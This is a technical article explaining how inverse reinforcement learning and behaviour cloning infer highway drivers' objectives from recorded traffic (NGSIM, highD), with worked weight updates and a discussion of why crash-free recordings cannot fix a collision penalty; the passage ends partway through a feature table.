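# Learning highway driving decisions from human demonstrations, and what the inferred objectives mean for the safety of automated vehicles

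## How a driver's objectives can be inferred from highway recordings

Traffic law only partly determines when an automated vehicle on a highway should overtake, which gap it should take when merging, and how closely it should follow the vehicle ahead. One way to make these decisions is to record people driving, work out what they were trying to achieve, and have the vehicle pursue the same objectives. Inferring the objective that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers tried it on a simulated highway in 2004 and have since applied it to film of real traffic.

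An overhead recording might show a car in the middle lane travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and closing on a truck travelling at 22. A third vehicle is approaching from behind in the left lane. The car moves left in front of it and speeds up, and the third vehicle brakes slightly. The lane change takes about five seconds. The driver presumably wanted to go faster, but the recording would also fit a driver who dislikes sitting behind trucks or one who is about to leave by an exit on the left. The recording is still informative because it shows what the driver chose not to do. The driver could have stayed behind the truck or waited for the third vehicle to pass. If the driver judged the situation correctly, pulling out at that moment served the driver's purposes better than either alternative.

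### What one choice reveals

Those five seconds are a demonstration, a recorded stretch of human driving to learn from. Moving left is a high-level decision, meaning a choice of manoeuvre such as keeping lane, changing lane or taking a certain gap. The exact steering and braking are not part of that decision. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes the three usual parts of planning in an automated vehicle. Route planning picks the roads, behaviour planning picks among manoeuvres such as following, lane-changing and yielding, and trajectory planning computes the short path that carries the manoeuvre out. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), similarly separates selecting a behaviour from turning it into a motion the machine can physically perform. According to Hu and colleagues, developers mostly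 confine learning to the upper level and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer.

An objective, or reward function, is a formula that scores driving, and the analyst assumes that the driver prefers what scores higher. The ingredients of the formula are features, meaning measurable properties such as speed, acceleration or time headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, in seconds). Each feature counts in the score according to a number, its weight. For the lane change above, a very small objective might be

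score = a × (average speed) − b × (braking forced on others)

with a and b as the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving left gains the driver 4 m/s over staying put and makes the vehicle behind brake at 1 m/s². A driver who always picks the higher-scoring option, and who moves left, has shown that 4a is greater than b. A minute later the same driver stays behind another truck, when pulling out would have gained only 1 m/s and forced the same braking. So a is less than b. Two choices have told the analyst that one unit of braking forced on somebody else weighs between one and four times as much, for this driver, as one metre per second of speed.

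Real drivers do not choose this exactly, so practical methods, such as the maximum entropy method, replace the hard inequalities with probabilities. A driver's action is still evidence about the weights only when compared with the other actions the driver could have taken.

### Copying the action or inferring the objective

Behaviour cloning uses the same film more directly. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. The learning is supervised. In one training pair, for example, the situation (own speed 25 m/s, slower truck ahead, vehicle approaching on the left) is the input and "move left" is the correct answer. After many thousands of such pairs, the program can supply an answer for a new situation, but it does not infer why the driver moved left. IRL takes the same pairs and returns the weights a and b. The vehicle then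 also needs a planner to search for the manoeuvre that scores highest under those weights.

Cloning is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but its small errors are known to compound. A cloned policy that drifts slightly towards the side of the road reaches situations that few human drivers in the data encountered, so its next action is worse, and it may end up off the road. IRL has drawbacks too, since someone must choose the features in advance and supply a model of how the surrounding vehicles would have reacted to paths that nobody drove.

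The main argument for inferring a reward function despite those drawbacks is that it transfers better than a policy when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) makes this argument, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the preferences behind it may still hold. In the lane-change case, a lower speed limit would make many of the cloned answers wrong, while a driver's trade-off between speed and other people's braking might stay the same, though it might not. The argument is conceptual, and only tests on new roads and new drivers can show how well it holds in traffic.

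One reason to infer a driver's objective from recordings is that it is hard to specify by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004) make this classic argument in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Writing down the objective, or reward function, means giving each of these a weight. Although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. They reported that engineers in industry tend to tweak the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. The abstract of *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* likewise describes hand-tuning in general as tedious for the expert and typically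 poor at generalising.

Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway to show how quickly a hand-written rule becomes inadequate. Suppose the designer awards +1 for every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and the nearest car in the traffic closer together, and −1 for every action that increases the difference. This rule rewards speed matching but ignores whether the car merges at a safe distance behind one vehicle or far too close in front of the next. The designer therefore adds a term for spacing, then has to balance the two, and so on. Recordings of people merging already contain some balance of these considerations, if one can extract it.

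### Early work, 2000 to 2015

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the general problem of finding the reward function behind optimal behaviour. They also recognised that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, a difficulty the field still faces. Even a function that scores everything zero fits all behaviour. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most.

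Abbeel and Ng turned this into a procedure for learning a task, and sidestepped part of the difficulty. If the score is a weighted sum of features, then the long-run score of a policy π is

V(π) = w · μ(π)

where w is the list of weights and μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time, with later moments counting for less. Now let a learner's μ lie within a small distance ε of the human driver's. Then the two scores also lie within ε of each other, for any w whose length is at most 1, and that includes the driver's true weights, whatever they are. So the learner can do about as well as the driver without ever finding out what the driver wanted. The procedure starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool, and repeats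 until the margin falls below ε.

The driving experiment used a simulated highway with three lanes and drivable ground on either side. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other vehicles, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The program used 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle in it. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane, and the learned weights reflected this, at −0.077 for collisions and +0.032 for the right lane. The "nasty" style consisted of hitting as many cars as possible, and its learned weight for collisions was +0.234. In all five cases, the learned driving style recognisably resembled the demonstration.

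Much of that success rests on human judgement. The researchers picked a policy by inspection after 30 rounds of the procedure, and since nobody had written down a true objective for the five styles, they could report only the feature averages and a qualitative match in driving style. They also warned that the procedure does not necessarily recover the true reward. The nasty driver is the useful case for safety because the method gave collisions a positive value, as the demonstrator had, and nothing in the mathematics prevented it.

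In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard returned to individual driving styles. They described driving with smooth continuous curves instead of the five actions available in the 2004 simulator. Their program computes the best curve under the current weights, compares its features with those of the path the person drove, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) argue that using a single best curve to represent everything the driver might have done is a strong assumption, because people often drive less than optimally and several different manoeuvres may be about equally good.

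### The recordings

Many of these studies use vehicle movements that the US Federal Highway Administration collected for research on traffic simulation, in its Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM). On 15 June 2005, eight synchronised cameras on top of a 36-storey building filmed about 640 metres of the southbound US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. This stretch has five main lanes, plus an auxiliary lane between the on-ramp at Ventura Boulevard and the off-ramp at Cahuenga Boulevard. On 13 April that year, the programme had filmed a site in Emeryville, across the bay from San Francisco. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) covers 45 minutes of traffic there, filmed by seven cameras along about 500 metres of six lanes with an on-ramp. Custom software converted the video into each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. The U.S. Department of Transportation's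 *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* also includes two city streets, one in Los Angeles and one in Atlanta.

German researchers later got a similar view from a drone, which needs no tall building and can move between sites. The highD recordings show ordinary stretches of motorway near Cologne, and exiD shows interchanges, where drivers have to merge and exit. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which describes a newer camera installation along an interstate in Tennessee, compares the earlier datasets as follows.

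| Recording | Place | Year | Lanes | Road length | Duration | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM US-101 | Los Angeles | 2005 | 5–6 | 0.64 km | 0.75 hours | 9,206 |
| highD | Cologne | 2018 | 2–3 | 0.42 km | 16.5 hours | 110,500 |
| exiD | Aachen and Cologne | 2021 | 2–4, at interchanges | 0.42 km | 16.1 hours | 69,172 |

The recordings cover many vehicles but show each one only briefly. In the US-101 film that Huang and colleagues used, recorded from 7:50 to 8:05 in the morning, a car stays in view for about 50 to 70 seconds. Over 640 metres, that is an average speed of 33 to 46 km/h, so the weights learned from this slow rush-hour traffic describe drivers who had little chance to go fast. On a German motorway, a car doing 110 km/h crosses the 420 metres recorded in highD in about 14 seconds.

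A minute of driving is not much data for learning one person's preferences. Huang and colleagues cut each car's track into 50 five-second pieces, learned from 35 chosen at random and tested on the other 15. The pieces total 250 seconds, but each track lasts at most 70, so they must overlap heavily. Nearly every test piece therefore shares some seconds of driving with a piece used for learning. Good results on these tests are weak evidence that the learned preferences would predict the same driver's behavior on another day.

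Small position errors can cause large errors in speed and acceleration, because both are calculated from differences between successive positions. If the software places a car 10 centimetres too far forward in a single frame, then at ten frames a second the car appears to be going 1 m/s too fast in one interval and 1 m/s too slow in the next. The apparent acceleration is then off by 20 m/s², about twice what the hardest braking produces. Huang and colleagues found the original US-101 tracks "full of observation noise" and smoothed them by fitting cubic curves over two-second windows. The human paths were still too jittery to compare with the smooth candidate trajectories (paths the driver could have taken from the same starting point) that their program generated, so they replaced each human path with a polynomial curve that had the same start and end conditions. This is a reasonable repair,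 but it means that the weights their objective gives to acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) describe a smoothed version of what the driver did.

The tracking system can also lose a vehicle, which breaks the record of a single drive into pieces. *I-24 MOTION* lists these fragmented trajectories among its known faults. Textbook definitions of IRL usually leave out these errors. Arora and Doshi, for instance, define the basic problem by assuming that the analyst observes every trajectory perfectly, and treat faulty observation as an extension.

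### What the camera cannot see

Highway recordings do not show where a driver is going, and better cameras would not change that. A driver on US-101 who slows down and moves across to the right may be leaving at Cahuenga Boulevard. An objective built only from speed, comfort and distance has no term for taking an exit, so fitting it to this manoeuvre lowers the weight on speed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden intentions, including navigational goals, govern a driver's actions. They concentrate on the main lanes, leave out ramp merging, and assume that a driver's weights stay constant over the stretch.

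The recordings also don't show whether a driver is paying attention. A driver who gets within half a second of a truck because of a phone looks the same from a rooftop as one who is content to follow that closely, so both will be inferred to tolerate short headways. Each vehicle is identified only by a number, and the same commuter recorded on two mornings appears as two unrelated drivers. The data don't include age, experience or accident history, so researchers can select careful drivers only by how they drive during that one minute.

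The most serious gap for safety is crashes. If every vehicle in the table had covered the full length of its road, the three sets together would hold about 81,000 vehicle-kilometres. American drivers average several hundred thousand kilometres between crashes that the police record, so one would expect to find none, or perhaps one. The effect shows in how Huang and colleagues handled collisions. Some of the alternative paths that their program generates do end in a crash, but the recorded drivers supply no collisions to set against them. Such data indicate that crashing is bad without fixing how bad. The researchers set the weight on collisions by hand, at −10, and found that this modelled human driving more accurately than trying to learn it. One term that matters a great deal to safety thus came from the designers, in a method whose purpose is to spare designers that job. (A crash does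 figure in *I-24 MOTION*, as a cause of missing data: it damaged the hardware on one camera pole and broke up the trajectories there.)

### When did the driver decide?

A highway recording contains the positions of cars but doesn't mark when a driver decided to change lanes. To learn from a lane change, the analyst must choose a moment when the driver still had the options open, because the speeds and gaps at that moment are the conditions under which the driver chose. The moment when the car crosses the lane marking is easy to find, but by then the driver has already decided. Analysts commonly trace the car's path back from the crossing to the point where its sideways speed first exceeded some threshold.

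Lanes on US-101 are 3.66 metres wide. If a car moves from the middle of one lane to the middle of the next along a smooth curve lasting five seconds, its sideways speed passes 0.1 m/s after about 0.4 seconds and 0.3 m/s after about 0.7, and its centre crosses the marking at 2.5 seconds. The choice of speed threshold therefore hardly matters in this clean case, but using the crossing puts the decision about two seconds late. If the vehicle in the left lane is closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by roughly ten metres in that time. The analyst then records the driver as accepting a gap about ten metres shorter than the one the driver saw at the start of the lane change, and a vehicle that learned from such data would cut in too close.

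Real tracks are noisier. An error of 10 centimetres in one frame appears as a sideways speed of 1 m/s, well above either threshold, so the tracks have to be smoothed first, which blurs the moment the movement began. Drivers also wander within their lanes, so a low threshold can date the decision too early, at an unrelated drift. A high threshold dates slow, careful lane changes later than abrupt ones. Even a perfect measurement of the motion would miss the seconds before it, when the driver looked in the mirror and decided to change lanes.

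Decisions to stay in lane are even harder to identify, because they leave no movement to detect. A driver who looks at a gap but stays behind the truck gives evidence about the weights, as in the invented example earlier, and so does one who starts to pull out and then returns. A search that starts from line crossings misses both. Huang and colleagues avoid the search by treating every five-second piece as one choice, made at its first frame, whether or not the car changes lane. This counts the decisions to stay, but a piece that begins halfway through a lane change is also recorded as a new decision to finish it, based on the gap at that point, some seconds after the driver actually chose.

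## Learning objectives by comparing the path taken with other possible paths

A recording contains only the path the driver took, so maximum entropy IRL has to construct the alternatives. The version that Huang and colleagues applied to the US-101 recordings takes five seconds of driving and generates other paths from the same starting point. It simulates how the surrounding vehicles would have responded to each path and measures each path's features. It then adjusts the weights on those features to make the driver's path as probable as possible. The method assumes that a driver considers a limited number of plans, scores them, and usually picks one of the better ones.

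The method was first used for route planning, where a driver picks among a finite number of roads. Ziebart introduced the maximum entropy principle into IRL and applied it to this problem, according to You, Lu and colleagues (2019) in *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*. They also kept the options finite in their own highway simulation, dividing the road around the car into cells that were either occupied or empty. This gives 320 traffic situations, or 960 after distinguishing straight roads from left and right bends, but it leaves out the vehicles' speeds. In real traffic, speed and position vary continuously and there are infinitely many possible paths, so a program can only compare the driver's path with a sample of them.

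### Generating the alternatives

Huang and colleagues vary the speed at the end of the five seconds from 7 m/s below the starting speed to 7 m/s above it, and they let the car end in its own lane or the lane to its left or right. The position along the road is a fourth-degree polynomial in time, whose five coefficients follow from the position, speed and acceleration at the start and the speed and acceleration at the end. The sideways position needs a fifth-degree polynomial because the end position is also set. Every candidate ends with zero acceleration and no sideways movement.

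These curves are gentle. For a car travelling steadily at 25 m/s, the slowest candidate drops to 18 m/s and brakes hardest halfway through, at 1.5 × 7 / 5 = 2.1 m/s². A car on a dry road can brake roughly four times as hard. Moving into the next lane, 3.66 metres away, requires a sideways acceleration of at most about 0.85 m/s². The comparison therefore leaves out emergency stops and swerves, as well as lane changes that a driver starts and then abandons. The weight on acceleration comes only from mild manoeuvres, so a planner that used it to judge an emergency stop would be extrapolating. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their candidates may not cover every manoeuvre, and suggest splitting the five seconds into one-second steps with a new target for each.

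Each candidate then runs in a simulator built on the recording. The other vehicles follow their recorded tracks until the candidate's car is directly in front of one of them and too close. From then on, a car-following formula called the intelligent driver model sets that vehicle's speed, and vehicles further back may have to slow down too. With the settings in the first version of the study, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), "too close" means less than about 35 metres for a vehicle travelling at 27 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. The formula controls only speed, so a simulated driver who is cut off can brake but can't change lanes. The method also assumes that the real driver correctly predicted these reactions.

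### The features

The first version of the study gives the following formulas, where abs means the size of a number regardless of its sign.

| Feature | Value at each moment |
|---|---|
| Speed | abs(own speed − desired speed) |
| Comfort, along the road | abs(acceleration) |
| Comfort, sideways | abs(sideways acceleration) |
| Jerk | abs(rate of change of acceleration along the road) |
| Front risk | exp(−h²), where h is the time headway to the vehicle ahead |
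| Rear risk | exp(−h²), where h is the time headway of the vehicle behind |
| Effect on others | sum, over affected vehicles, of the speed each has lost |

The program adds up each feature along the path and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The latest version also has a collision feature.

The front-risk formula gives 0.78 at a headway of half a second, 0.37 at one second and 0.02 at two. Beyond two seconds the feature is practically zero, so the objective cannot represent the difference between a driver who likes a two-second gap and one who likes four. The formula also leaves out the speed of the vehicle ahead, so at any given moment a one-second headway counts the same whether the truck in front is braking hard or pulling away.

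### From scores to probabilities

The score of a path is the weighted sum of its features, or w · f for short. The probability that the driver takes the path is

P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all the candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that scores one point more than another is therefore 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores three points more is 20 times as likely. This is the assumption of noisily rational choice. A driver who sometimes takes the second-best path fits it without difficulty.

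The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Gammelli and colleagues describe the aim as finding a probability distribution over paths that has the same average features as the human driving. Many distributions meet that condition. Maximum entropy IRL chooses the most spread-out one, which assumes the least beyond those averages, and that distribution is exponential. Strictly, Z is an integral over every possible path, which the sum over candidates approximates.

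In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) multiply the score by a number, β, which describes how reliably the driver picks the best path, and set β to 1. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the size of a fitted weight reflects both how much a driver cares about something and how consistently the driver acts on it. Only the ratios between weights describe trade-offs.

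To fit the weights, the program looks for the values that make the recorded paths most probable. It starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. For one demonstration, this direction, the gradient, is

gradient = f(human path) − Σ P(candidate) × f(candidate)

The weight on a feature goes up if the human path has more of that feature than the model's current expected amount, and down if it has less. With many demonstrations, the program averages their gradients and stops adjusting the weights when the model's expected features match those of the human driving. The latest version of Huang and colleagues' method also uses regularisation, a standard way to prevent extreme weights. It adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, which pulls them towards zero.

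### One update by hand

Suppose a driver has three options and changes left. The numbers below are invented, and a higher speed value simply means going faster.

| Path | Speed | Front risk | Braking forced on others | Probability at zero weights | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Change left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.372 |
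| Slow down | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.316 |

With all weights at zero, all three paths score zero and are equally likely. The expected features are then plain averages of 0.6 for speed, 0.333 for front risk and 0.167 for forced braking. Subtracting them from the features of the lane change gives a gradient of (0.2, −0.133, 0.233). With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights. The lane change now scores 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.233 = 0.227, compared with 0.053 for keeping lane and 0.063 for slowing down. Its probability rises from 0.333 to about 0.372.

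The weight on forced braking came out positive and larger than the weight on speed, which suggests that the driver likes making other people brake. We can't tell from this single example whether the driver likes it or only tolerates it, because the fastest path also forced the most braking. Running the program for more steps would exaggerate both weights further. The lane change has the highest value of any candidate for both speed and forced braking, so both weights would keep growing unless a penalty limited them.

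A second example can correct the sign. Suppose the same driver later has the same three options, except that moving left would now force braking of 0.9, and the driver keeps lane. The two lane changes differ only in the braking they force on others, and the driver accepted 0.4 and refused 0.9. Any weights that rank the driver's choice first both times must therefore penalize forced braking. The average of the two gradients at zero weights is (0.1, 0.017, −0.05), where forced braking has the correct sign. Front risk now has a small value with the wrong sign, so two examples are still too few for three weights.

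### Why the recordings cannot set the weight on collisions

For forced braking, the correction came from a driver who accepted some of it and refused more. Nothing similar can happen with collisions when no recorded driver crashes. Let the collision feature be 1 for a candidate that ends in a crash and 0 for every other path. Its value for the human path is then always 0, and the formula for the gradient becomes

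gradient for the collision weight = 0 − P(crash)

where P(crash) is the total probability that the model currently gives to the crashing candidates. This is negative whenever at least one candidate crashes. Every step lowers the weight, however low it already is. The steps get smaller as the crashing candidates become less probable, but without a penalty they never stop, and the final value depends on when someone halts the program.

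With a penalty, the weight settles where the push from the data and the pull of the penalty balance. A simplified case shows what determines that point. Suppose that all candidates are equally good apart from the crash, and that the program subtracts λ × (weight)² from the average log-probability it is maximising. The collision weight then settles at these values:

| Share of candidates that crash | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
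|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −4.7 | −2.8 |

The driver is the same in all four cases and never crashes. The weight varies by a factor of more than three because of the penalty and the way the program generates its candidates, neither of which reflects how bad drivers think a crash is. By contrast, drivers sometimes accept short headways, so the recordings can determine a finite weight on front risk.

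Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 for the sake of accuracy, which also avoids this dependence. If a crash counts once in the score, this weight makes a crashing path about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise identical safe one, so crashing candidates have almost no effect on the fit of the other weights. The first version of the study excluded these candidates as infeasible.

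A weight of −10 greatly understates how strongly people avoid crashes. If every five-second scene offered one safe path and one crashing path that was otherwise equally good, a driver who chose with the odds this weight implies would crash about once every 31 hours of driving, whereas real drivers go thousands of hours between police-recorded crashes. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring path would not crash by chance in this way, but with any finite weight it could still choose a collision if the other terms outweighed the penalty.

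The same problem can arise with states that are harmless but rare. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes fitting a planner to people who were almost always at cruising speed. Without low-speed examples, the fit does not establish a cost for standing still, although the planner has to start from rest. The researchers therefore drew a quarter of their 900 examples from moments below 0.6 m/s. They also required every weight on a cost to be zero or positive, which would have prevented the learned objective in the example above from rewarding a car for making others brake. Drawing more examples works for standing still because people do it safely all the time, but nobody can collect crashes in the same way.

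### What the fitted weights show

Huang and colleagues fitted weights to individual drivers and found that keeping front and rear risk low mattered to most of them. The importance of speed, comfort and the effect on others varied from one driver to the next. One driver, whose weight on speed was higher than those on comfort, came up behind a slower vehicle. Moving left would have slowed the car behind in that lane, which carried a considerable penalty under this driver's weights. The model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did. Another driver cared most about comfort and stayed in lane although the left lane was faster. The model gave staying in lane a probability of 88%. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they show how to read the weights but are little evidence of how often the model is right.

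The overall test used 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. The error is the distance between the real car's position after five seconds and the model's prediction, using whichever of the three most probable candidate paths came closest. With a separate set of weights for each driver, the average error was 2.066 metres on pieces of driving held back from fitting. This was 23% lower than the 2.681 metres for a single shared set, learned from 150 pieces of driving by 20 vehicles. On the pieces used for fitting, the errors were 1.572 metres with personal weights and 2.231 metres with shared weights.

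Some of that advantage may come from the overlap in time between training and test pieces, which favours personal weights over a set pooled from 20 vehicles. Among older models, two hand-tuned formulas, one for following and one for changing lanes, together had an error of 4.504 metres, and assuming constant speed gave 4.986 metres. This comparison favours the learned objectives, because they were scored on the best of three predictions and each older model made only one.

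An error of two metres is small compared with the 45 to 65 metres that a car covered in five seconds in this slow traffic. Its effect on safety depends on its direction, which the measure leaves out. Being two metres too far along the road hardly matters in a 30-metre gap, but the same error sideways puts the car across the lane marking.

Huang and colleagues also tested the simulated reactions by switching them off, so that the other vehicles kept to their recorded tracks whatever the candidate did. The error on the training pieces fell slightly, from 1.572 to 1.533 metres, but the error on held-back pieces grew. They suggest that when nobody makes room, many lane changes that were possible in reality end in a simulated crash or near miss, so the model compares the driver's path with too few realistic alternatives. Removing the effect on others from the objective increased both errors.

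All these tests used the recorded movements of the surrounding vehicles, which a car on the road cannot know in advance. When the researchers replaced them with forecasts, the error with personal weights rose from 2.066 to 2.316 metres, while the error with shared weights barely changed, at 2.722. The objective has only ranked the researchers' own candidate paths, and they write that whether it would work as the goal of a program that learns by acting freely in traffic "requires further investigation". Such a program could find paths unlike any candidate, and the fit does not guarantee that the objective would score those paths well.

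### Choosing a better set of candidates

Because Z is a sum over candidates, the way a program picks them affects the weights. Suppose that in the worked example the program had produced ten nearly identical versions of keeping lane instead of one. Even with the driver's behavior unchanged, the expected front risk at zero weights would rise from 0.333 to 0.458, and the push on the front-risk weight would nearly double, from −0.133 to −0.258.

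Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. They used footage of two American roundabouts, with 113 tracks of cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another. Resampling made the human paths more probable in both cases. The average distance between the predicted and actual paths fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for free driving but did not improve for merging, where it was 0.067 metres without resampling and 0.072 with it.

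A planner generates their candidates in three stages. It first treats a path as an elastic band that obstacles repel and lane centres attract, and keeps only the bands that touch no obstacles. A steering controller then smooths the path so that a car can follow it. Finally, the program calculates the fastest speed profile that the car's limits allow and varies it, separately for passing first and for yielding.

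No candidate in this set collides with anything, so the collision weight has no effect on the comparison. The set already accounts for the driver's wish to avoid a crash, and the remaining weights describe preferences among safe paths. This may partly explain why the weights on distance are so small. In merging traffic, with the weight on acceleration along the road set to 1, the two distance features had weights of 0.007 and 0.022. The scaling of the features also affects these numbers. They do not show that drivers hardly care about distance, and a planner that used these weights without the collision filter would leave out most of the drivers' caution.

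Wu and colleagues compared their sampler with three other ways of handling Z, using held-out tracks from the same roundabouts.

| Method | Treatment of Z | Error, free driving | Error, merging | Training time, free / merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sampled paths | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 6 / 5 min |
| Laplace approximation | Smooth curve fitted around the human path | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 60 / 90 min |
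| Single best path, as Kuderer and colleagues used | One optimal path for each set of weights | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 1,800 / 1,260 min |
| Guided cost learning | Paths from a neural network | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 40 / 30 min |

Sampling is fast because the program generates the candidates once and then only reweights them. The neural network had just 80 free-driving tracks to learn from, which Wu and colleagues suggest was too few. Their result of 0.21 metres is not directly comparable with the two metres of Huang and colleagues, because they define the alternatives as paths with the same start and goal as the human one, which makes the prediction much easier.

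*Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) applies the Laplace approximation to highway lane changes from NGSIM and highD. This method needs no candidate paths because it estimates Z from the slope and curvature of the score at the human path. In effect, it compares that path with slightly different versions of itself. This suits the question of whether drivers leave more room around a vehicle that moves erratically. Adding a feature for this brought the model's paths about 6% closer to the human ones on average. But all the demonstrations are lane changes, and the objective rewards reaching the target lane, so the weights describe how people carry out a lane change and cannot explain why they decided to make one.

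*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) takes its candidate paths from the planner that would later drive the car. This Volkswagen planner searches combinations of acceleration and steering, producing about 4,000 paths in every planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The program finds the path closest to what the human did and treats it as the driver's choice. The weights then apply to the kind of options the planner will face on the road. If no path comes close enough, the program drops that moment from training, so driving that the planner cannot reproduce never influences the weights.

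The tests took place on city streets, with recognition of other road users switched off. The 12 features include speed, jerk, lane position and distance to the kerb, but nothing about gaps in traffic. Starting from random weights, learning cut the average distance between the planner's path and the human's by 73% on straight sections and 43% on curves. Random weights are easy to improve on, and when learning started from weights that an expert had tuned by hand, the reductions were only 22% and 4%. On curves, then, the hand-tuned weights already matched the human's path about as closely as the learned ones. In this design, the learned objective determines only the style of driving. For safety, Rosbach and colleagues rely on separate constraints that the final path must also satisfy.

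### Changes since 2025

The side-by-side navigation study still uses candidate sampling, in nearly the same way as Rosbach and colleagues. The planner's own paths are the candidates, and the one closest to the path actually driven is treated as the driver's choice. The average log-probability of that choice was −4.774 for random guessing, −3.786 with all weights equal and −3.346 with fitted weights. About two thirds of the improvement over chance therefore came from using sensible features, and the rest came from fitting their weights.

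Candidate sets have also grown. For each traffic scene from NGSIM, *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) generates 38,115 three-second paths, and it adds terms for what drivers communicate to each other through their movements. Training takes about two and a half hours. The sampler of Wu and colleagues has become a standard baseline. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses it to learn a single objective for 819 vehicles, and compares the result with a model in which drivers play a game against each other. This implementation of the sampler assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant velocity, so it omits the reactions that Huang and colleagues simulated.

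Other work replaces the hand-made features. *GoIRL* (2025) keeps the exponential formula but has a neural network assign a reward to each cell of a grid laid over the road, then uses these rewards to predict several possible paths for a vehicle. Researchers don't have to list in advance what drivers care about, but they no longer get a short list of weights to inspect. *IRL-VLA* (2025) uses a learned reward to train a large network that drives from sensor data.

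Adversarial IRL also replaces the fixed candidates. One network generates driving behaviour, a second is trained to distinguish it from recorded human driving, and the second network's output serves as the reward for the first. According to a survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), researchers have applied the technique to highways and value it for producing realistic and varied behaviour. Designers may still have to set part of the reward by hand. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), which uses adversarial IRL to predict human driving, sets a constant in the reward to 5 to promote "survival", so that the simulated driver earns more reward by staying in the simulation than by ending it early.

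## Learning lane-change and merging decisions directly

A highway driver has only a few manoeuvres to choose from at any moment, so a program can learn to pick one without comparing thousands of paths. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller (2023) train such a program on recordings of German traffic in *High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*. The program simulates the probable outcome of each manoeuvre and summarises it in seven numbers. It then learns how much each number counted in the recorded drivers' choices. They call this behaviour cloning because the program learns which option people take, but its weighted features make it closely related to IRL.

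On the open road, the program chooses among five options: keeping the car in its lane at the current speed, slowing down, speeding up, or moving into the gap on the left or right. When the car is merging from an on-ramp, the program considers up to four vehicles in the target lane, and the car can go in front of any of them or behind the last. A separate planner then works out the steering and braking.

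Rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) restrict these options before any learning takes place. RSS is a published set of formal safety rules that includes a minimum safe distance computed from speeds, reaction time and braking limits. The car may move sideways only while it keeps this distance to both vehicles that form the gap. If it loses that distance because someone cuts in or the on-ramp is running out, it brakes hard as an emergency fallback.

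### Simulating each option 500 times

For each option, the program runs 500 short simulations from the current scene, in which the car keeps to that option and the other vehicles behave partly at random. It averages over the 500 runs to get the features, which all lie between 0 and 1. In *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation that develops the method further, each simulation lasts up to 12 seconds and advances in steps of 0.3 seconds.

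| Feature | Definition in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − abs(average speed / desired speed − 1) |
| Completion time | time the manoeuvre takes, as a share of the longest simulated time; a failed attempt counts as 1 |
| Success | share of runs in which the car completes the manoeuvre |
| Comfort | 1 − average abs(acceleration) / hardest possible braking |
| Risk | share of runs in which the car has to fall back |
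| Politeness, speed | the lowest speed feature among the surrounding vehicles |
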